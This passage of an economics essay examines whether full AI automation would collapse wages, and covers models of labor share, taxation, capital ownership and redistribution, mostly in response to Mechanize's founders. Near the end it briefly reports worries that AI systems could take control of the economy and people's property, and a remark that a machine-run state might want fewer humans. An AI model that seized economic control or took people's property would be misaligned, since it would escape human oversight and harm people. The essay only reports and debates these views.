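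The argument depends on people and computing power being the only scarce inputs. People in a zone without AI would also need land, and they would have to outbid the AI economy for it. Restrepo acknowledges this and adds that wages and land rents combined would still rise, but that would be little help to workers who rent.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo's paper, find the benefit to workers "much less assured". They note that rare materials might limit growth whatever AI can do. They also object that Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has no automation. Today's workers already have many machines, so what matters to them is the move from today's economy to full automation. Past automation lowered wages when it took over the most expert parts of a job.

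Even if the average wage rose, some people could lose a lot. In Restrepo's model, people move gradually from one task to another when computing power limits automation. When automation is held back by a lack of better algorithms, wages change abruptly. People whose work AI can't yet do may earn a large premium, which disappears as soon as AI learns the last of their tasks.

### Collapse before full automation

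Wages could also fall while some work still needs people. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models an economy in which every task is necessary to some degree and AI takes over tasks in order of how much computation they require. Automation raises wages by making the economy more productive, but it also lowers them by crowding workers into the remaining tasks. The productivity effect is larger at first, so wages rise, but the crowding effect later exceeds it and wages fall.

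The point at which wages start to fall depends on how much capital there is. Korinek and Suh give an example with ten units of capital for each unit of labor and tasks that are hard to substitute for one another. Wages rise steeply until about 80% of tasks are automated, and then drop by about 85%. By the time AI can do 91% of tasks, labor is no longer scarcer than capital and earns the same return. The remaining 9% of tasks don't keep wages up, because the entire workforce is competing to do them.

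More investment can delay this by making labor scarce again. Korinek and Suh simulated four scenarios:

- If AI automates 1% of the remaining tasks each year, wages and output both grow at roughly 2% a year indefinitely.
- If it automates everything within 20 years, wages grow slightly and then collapse before the end.
- If it takes only five years, the collapse comes after about three.
- If a burst of automation leaves behind many tasks that AI can't do, wages collapse but start to recover around the ninth year, when capital has caught up.

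Adding a fixed input with an exponent of 0.1 makes wages eventually fall even in the first scenario. They peak after about ten years, and labor is no longer scarce after 25.

The wage collapse in these simulations is also only partial. With the starting values Korinek and Suh chose, full automation leaves the wage at about 36% of its original level, where it stays while output grows by 18% a year. Trammell objects that there is no good way to choose that final level, because it depends on which parameter stays fixed as machines become perfect substitutes for people, and other reasonable choices could give almost any result. The simulations are more useful for showing that the speed of automation affects wages and that wages can reverse suddenly.

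Korinek and Suh also find that society could keep wages growing by reserving enough jobs, such as judge and priest, for people even after AI could do them. Slowing automation would also help workers, but everyone would give up a growing amount of output.

### Would people still pay for people?

Customers might reserve some jobs for humans even if no law does. A robot cannot give a concert by human musicians, however well it plays. If people will always pay for such things, full automation in the strict sense can never happen, because some paid tasks would by definition require humans.

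Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) shows how even a mild preference of this kind could make a big difference. It imagines a consumer whose satisfaction is

10 · (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is now the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human services. Machine-made goods can provide ten times as much satisfaction in total, but people eventually have enough of them. With L fixed at 1, labor's share of spending is 9% when K is 1, 52% when K is 5, and 99% when K is 10. Machines become so productive that their goods cost almost nothing, and people spend nearly all their money on one another.

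The essay nevertheless concludes that human services will probably only slow the decline of the labor share, mainly because people keep inventing new things to want. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that everyone would one day have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the rest of their income on songs, but new goods such as cars and smartphones came along instead. Original Coca-Cola had more than half of US soda sales in 1940 and has less than a fifth now, because rivals kept introducing new drinks.

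Human services also take up the customer's time. Someone who prefers a driverless taxi won't take even a free ride with a human driver, and if AI entertainment becomes extraordinary, an evening at the theater will mean missing more of it. Some people would still go. Thompson and colleagues make a good case for sports, where the point is to watch people struggle. But a few star athletes could earn a fortune while almost everyone else earned nothing.

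But even a tiny labor share might support decent wages. US arts, entertainment and recreation currently pay less than 0.6% of GDP in wages, according to Forethought. Spread over all 165 million US workers, that would be about $1,100 each. If output grew a hundredfold and the share stayed the same, it would be about $109,000 each, which is today's average. Wages would therefore depend on both the demand for human services and how much the economy grows.

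### What the labor market shows so far

US data from late 2026 show a weak job market but no collapse. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected a gain of about 90,000, and that unemployment fell to 4.0%. Unemployment fell partly because people left the labor force, 178,000 of them that month and a million over the year. Hourly wages rose by 3% in a year while prices rose by 3.7%, so the average hour of work bought about 0.7% less.

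AI is not to blame for all of this. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) pointed to high interest rates and inflation. One economist quoted by Rainey thought the economy was running out of people to hire. AI investment also helped manufacturers add 13,000 jobs.

These figures are evidence only about the effects of partial automation. Employers still need people for many tasks, capital is still plentiful relative to labor, and there are nowhere near a thousand AI workers for each human one. Rising wages wouldn't refute Barnett, because in Korinek and Suh's 20-year scenario wages grow for a while before they collapse. A better early sign would be falling pay in jobs AI still can't do, as displaced workers crowd into them.

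## Would people be better off without wages?

Mechanize's founders expect most people to become much richer even as their wages collapse. In *Life after work*, Barnett and colleagues point out that people also get income from investments, rent, pensions and welfare payments. Total income would rise because investors could keep adding AI workers. Most families already own something, such as a retirement account or a house, and in a far richer economy even small holdings would pay for a comfortable life. Governments, which have become more generous as their countries have grown richer, would support people who own nothing.

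Mechanize's founders cite child labor as a historical precedent. Farm children once began work as young as five because their families couldn't afford to keep them idle. Reapers, steel plows and power looms then raised output per hour until parents no longer needed the extra earnings, and governments built schools and outlawed most child labor. The founders think future laws may treat adult work the same way, as unnecessary or even inhumane.

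The end of child labor is a weaker precedent than it looks. Children could stop earning because their parents earned more, lived with them and cared about them. Under full automation, nobody in the household would have a good wage to share, and adults would depend on their own property or on taxes collected from strangers. Unlike working children, they would at least be able to vote.

The founders also compare humanity's future to the life of a Qatari citizen. Migrants make up about 94% of the workforce there, while citizens can retire at 50 on a minimum pension of more than $5,700 a month. With AI workers in place of the migrants, everyone could live like that. But Qatar pays for its pensions largely out of state-owned natural gas. Private shareholders own most AI companies, so other people would get some of the income only through taxes or by owning shares themselves.

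### A pension of $150,000

Barnett and colleagues call a tenfold rise in GDP a very conservative estimate. They write that if US tax revenue rose in proportion, the government could fix Social Security's finances, lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year on average.

Ten times today's federal revenue could fund a large payment to every adult. The federal government collected $4.8 trillion in the first 11 months of fiscal 2026 and spent $6.8 trillion, according to The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Hits $2 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). At that pace, it would collect about $5.2 trillion and spend about $7.4 trillion over the full year. Ten times that revenue, minus current spending, would leave about $45 trillion, or about $167,000 for each of roughly 270 million adults. Paying that much would require the rest of government to grow much more slowly than the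 economy.

Revenue is less certain to keep up. The Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review for April 2026* (2026) puts withheld income and payroll taxes, which come mostly from paychecks, at $2.2 trillion of the $3.3 trillion collected in seven months. If these taxes disappeared along with wages and all other receipts grew tenfold, the same calculation would give only $36,000 per adult.

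That is probably too gloomy, because income from capital would grow faster than the economy. It would rise 25-fold, from about 40% of a $30 trillion economy to nearly all of a $300 trillion one. If the other receipts also rose 25-fold, the government could pay each adult about $132,000. These figures are rough, since some of the other receipts are tariffs, but the payment would depend heavily on taxing capital. Ieong, Saputra and colleagues point out in *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base* that most rich countries currently tax capital significantly less than labor.

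A tenfold increase also takes about nine years at 30% growth and about 20 at 12%, so anyone whose wage collapsed early would need help long before the economy could support such a pension.

### Taxing an economy without wages

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate the most that taxes on labor could raise. As a share of output it is

s / (1 + ε·s)

where s is the labor share and ε measures how strongly people cut their hours when work pays less. With ε at 0.5, the maximum is about 46% of output when the labor share is 60%, and less than 5% when the labor share is 5%. Reaching even that would require a tax rate of about 98%.

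Korinek and Lockwood would rely on consumption taxes instead. A constant tax on spending takes the same fraction of a fortune whether its owner spends it now or in 20 years, so it doesn't discourage saving. A tax on investment returns takes more from people who wait to spend their money. Korinek and Lockwood estimate that a consumption tax of 37.5% could replace all current US taxes, given that Americans consume about two-thirds of their income. If the country consumed only half its income and invested the rest in machines, the rate would have to be 50%.

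A consumption tax would also miss any output that AI systems used for their own purposes. If these systems came to use much of the economy's output, Korinek and Lockwood would tax AI capital directly. In their simplest model, the best tax rate is about 4% a year, the rate at which people are commonly thought to discount the future.

But capital can move abroad. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect full automation to make this easier, because robot factories wouldn't need local workers. Patel is an investor in Mechanize. In the paper's example, an investor has equal holdings in two countries, and one raises its taxes. If all new money goes into the other country, that country will hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the first after around a decade at a 5% return, but within a year at a 100% return. A tax haven could therefore soon outgrow the countries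 trying to punish it.

Land can't be moved to avoid tax, but natural resources earn only about 5% of the world's income, so taxing them wouldn't raise enough. Trammell and Patel therefore want a progressive tax on capital with strong international coordination, and Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* proposes building on the existing global minimum tax for companies. ITIF (2026), a Washington technology-policy think tank, warns that shifting taxes onto capital could slow AI adoption and cut research spending. This is a real drawback, and Trammell and Patel agree that such taxes would slow growth more under full automation than they do now.

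### Who owns the capital?

The table roughly tests the claim that small holdings would be enough, using the distribution of US public stocks that Trammell and Patel report for 2023. The last column shows what each group would receive before taxes if all the income from a $300 trillion economy went to Americans in proportion to those holdings.

| Households by wealth | Share of stocks | Yearly income per adult |
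|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 54% | $60 million |
| Next 9% | 39% | $4.8 million |
| Next 40% | 6% | $167,000 |
| Bottom 50% | 1% | $22,000 |

Mechanize's founders are roughly right about the upper half, but the bottom half would average about a fifth of what a US worker earns today. Many would receive nothing, since 42% of Americans owned no stock in 2022. Those who did receive income would also have to reinvest part of it to keep up with economic growth.

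Owning a house would be of limited help to people without wages. Houses make up about half of the wealth of the poorest half of Americans, but an ordinary house contributes nothing to the production of chips or robots. Trammell and Patel note that the price of a median US home buys more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, so most of the home's value comes from the building and the neighbors rather than the land. Small investors also can't buy into some of the fastest-growing companies. Private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% now.

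Trammell and Patel expect the gap to keep widening, because rich people save more and can get better returns. Rising wages used to limit this, but full automation would remove that limit. They measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person has it all. It is 0.42 for US income before redistribution, and the highest on record for any country is 0.63. They think 0.95 is possible under full automation.

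This doesn't contradict the founders, who promise that most people will be better off than now, not that they will keep their share. Someone with $167,000 a year is well off even if a neighbor has $60 million. The neighbor could still outbid them for land and would have far more money to spend on politics.

The outlook is worse for inequality between countries. For about 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones, because imported machines made their underused workers more productive. Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up to slow or stop once those workers are no longer needed. Poor countries' natural resources wouldn't make up for it, partly because foreigners own some of them, including about half of South Africa's.

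Barnett and colleagues make an exception for people who own almost nothing when full automation arrives. They write that such people "may live dreary lives, and perhaps even starve", but they think the risk is small for citizens of rich democracies. Only about one person in six lives in a high-income country, so the exception is too large to treat as a minor qualification. The founders offer no plan for the people it covers.

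### Would the owners share?

The founders' best evidence from within rich countries is that public social spending has risen from less than 10% of GDP in the early 20th century to between 15% and 35% now. That share wouldn't have to rise further, because even 15% of a US economy ten times as large would come to $167,000 per adult.

They also argue that the rich couldn't prevent this. Campaign spending has only small effects on voters, they write, and if wealthy people controlled politics, they would already have abolished progressive taxes and welfare programs. That is a good argument against total control, but the rich could still have substantial influence. The evidence on current politics is mixed. In 2014 the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 proposed US policy changes and found that the views of average citizens had almost no effect after accounting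 for those of affluent people and interest groups. Critics replied that the middle class and the rich had agreed on about nine in ten of the proposals, and that the rich won only slightly more than half of the rest.

The history of welfare states may also be a poor guide to politics after full automation. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that citizens have bargaining power because leaders can't run an economy or an army without them. A government funded by AI revenue would be more like one funded by oil. Drago predicts that it would stop investing in schools, jobs and welfare because it would get nothing back. Welfare states grew while countries were getting richer and workers were gaining power, so their history doesn't show whether wealth alone would have been enough to produce them.

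Qatar is the kind of state Drago and Laine fear, yet it treats its citizens generously, so the curse is evidently avoidable. But Qataris can't vote out their ruler, and most people who live in Qatar don't receive the same generous treatment.

Trammell and Patel are more hopeful about democracy. Redistribution would become easier in one respect, since governments would no longer need to let people keep high earnings to encourage hard work. They also suggest that people could keep political power through their ability to cause destruction, for example with engineered viruses. One commenter on their essay replied that viruses would threaten humans far more than they would threaten a state run by machines, and would give such a state a reason to want fewer humans. The reply is convincing, and elections and laws passed before wages collapse look like a safer basis for sharing wealth than mutual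 threats.

Besiroglu suggested a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The New Republic's *The Left-Wing Policy That AI Evangelists Suddenly Love* objected that governments would have to enact it, and that trials so far have usually paid at most about $1,000 a month. Besiroglu told the magazine he was too busy to answer its questions.

### Machines that are barely cheaper

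Barnett and colleagues write that there is no scenario in which most people lose their jobs to machines without massive GDP gains. But if an AI worker cost $108,000 a year, just below the average US pay of $109,000, replacing all 165 million workers would save only $165 billion, or about half a percent of GDP. Workers would lose $18 trillion in wages. Firms could add more AI workers, but with capital fixed, the production function from earlier makes it profitable to add only about 2% more labor, which would raise output by 1.4%.

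In practice, people could keep their jobs by accepting a 1% pay cut. If pay is flexible, wages collapse only when AI is much cheaper than people, and then the gains are larger. At $50,000 per AI worker, wages would fall to $50,000, investors would expand the workforce about sevenfold, and output would roughly triple. After subtracting the cost of the AI workers, the economy would have about 56% more to distribute. Owners could fully compensate workers and still gain, but the country would fall far short of the tenfold increase that the $150,000 pension requires.

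Pay is often not that flexible, and firms may prefer layoffs to pay cuts. In a June 2026 interview with Patel, Trammell thought mass job loss without much growth was possible, but only under a narrow set of conditions. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind, worried more about this happening slowly. Automation replaced US telephone operators over about 20 years, and many ended up in worse-paid work. Patel noted that compensating a laid-off engineer who earned $200,000 would take a government check larger than most working people's pay.

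Robots may go through a long stage like this. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) found that robots can already do three-quarters of physical tasks in the US, mostly in limited settings, but are cost-competitive for only 0.3% of job tasks. If prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. With prices falling that slowly, firms would often switch to a robot when it was only slightly cheaper than a person.

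### Who would buy the output?

Another common objection is that people without wages couldn't buy what the machines make. Imas illustrates this in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* with an island of 100 workers and ten owners who live on fish and coconuts. Machines take over all the work and could produce 10,000 items a day. But the workers have no money, and each owner wants only ten fish and ten coconuts, so the island produces 200.

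His formal model sets output at

Y = C / (1 − m)

where C is spending that doesn't depend on current income and m is the fraction of each extra dollar that people spend. Workers spend 90 cents of it and owners 20 cents. With a labor share of 60%, m is 0.62, and a C of 38 gives an output of 100. If the labor share falls to 5%, m drops to 0.235. Cheaper goods raise C to 40, but output still falls to about 52.

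The result depends on owners neither spending nor investing most of their money. Imas also tried a version with investment, in which output falls to about 37 if interest rates can't drop far enough to make firms invest all the savings. He concluded that the conditions for a shrinking economy were too extreme, because people keep finding new things to want and governments would probably intervene first. Patel added that for the economy to shrink, owners would have to lose interest in building data centers just as AI became able to do everything.

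So the objection probably fails as a forecast of economic collapse, but the reason isn't very comforting. An economy can grow by using machines to build more machines. Its owners would then not need ordinary people as workers or customers, and would have no commercial reason to share with them.

Imas also describes a slower danger, based on a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues. In the model, young people save for retirement out of their wages, so when automation lowers wages, they save less and the country eventually has less capital. In one simulation, national income rises by 7.8% and then falls to 4.2% below where it started, though a higher saving rate prevents this. For both problems, Imas proposes a public investment fund that pays dividends to everyone, as Alaska's does, and gives people stakes they can't sell.

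### As soon as possible?

A public fund would help only if people kept control of it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *You Better Mechanize*, doubts that they would. Erdil had told Patel that people could make up for lost wages by owning capital. Mowshowitz expects AI systems to end up controlling the economy, and thinks people would then lose their capital too, since property rights have never been secure in the long term.

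In response to such fears, the founders argue that AI will become safer as developers test it and fix problems, as happened with cars and planes. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, note that language models became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5. They expect a long period in which AI systems are about as hard to control as Microsoft, which can resist outsiders but can't take over the world. If they are right, people will have time to notice and correct AI that threatens their property. But even perfectly obedient robots would work for whoever owned them, so this argument doesn't answer critics who worry about the owners.

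When Mechanize launched, Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, predicted "a huge loss for most humans". *The Big Tech Oligarchs War Against Workers* (2025), from Senator Sanders's office, later cited a Mechanize job advertisement in a passage about engineers who build their own replacements. Kevin Roose of the New York Times complained that the company had no new policy proposals for the transition. Barnett told Roose that if society became much wealthier, this would outweigh the harm of job losses. Greater total wealth would allow the winners to compensate the losers, but it wouldn't guarantee that they do. Even Patel, who has a stake in Mechanize, wrote that he and Trammell saw no obvious solution to the inequality they predicted.

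According to Mowshowitz, the founders argue for speed because people who might have lived to benefit die every year. They also give more weight to people alive today, because nobody can predict the distant future well, and they are unsure whether faster progress makes a good outcome more or less likely. Someone old or seriously ill could miss everything the founders promise if it were delayed by ten years.

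Sudden job losses might even help with redistribution. Imas pointed out that governments spent quickly during COVID, and that a sudden rise in unemployment would be a national emergency, whereas governments might not respond to a slow decline in pay. But emergency checks don't give anyone a share of the capital. Korinek and Lockwood recommend setting up public investment funds and better consumption taxes in advance, and Imas warned that broad ownership would take time to pay off.

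The promised wealth is a good reason to want full automation eventually, but not to want it as soon as possible. A few years' delay would postpone the gains without shrinking them, and governments could use the time to give people who own nothing a share of the capital before their wages collapse. If governments wasted those years, the delay would cause deaths and achieve nothing. But Trammell and Patel expect that who owns capital at the transition will shape incomes for generations, and a family that starts with nothing would have no wages to help it catch up.
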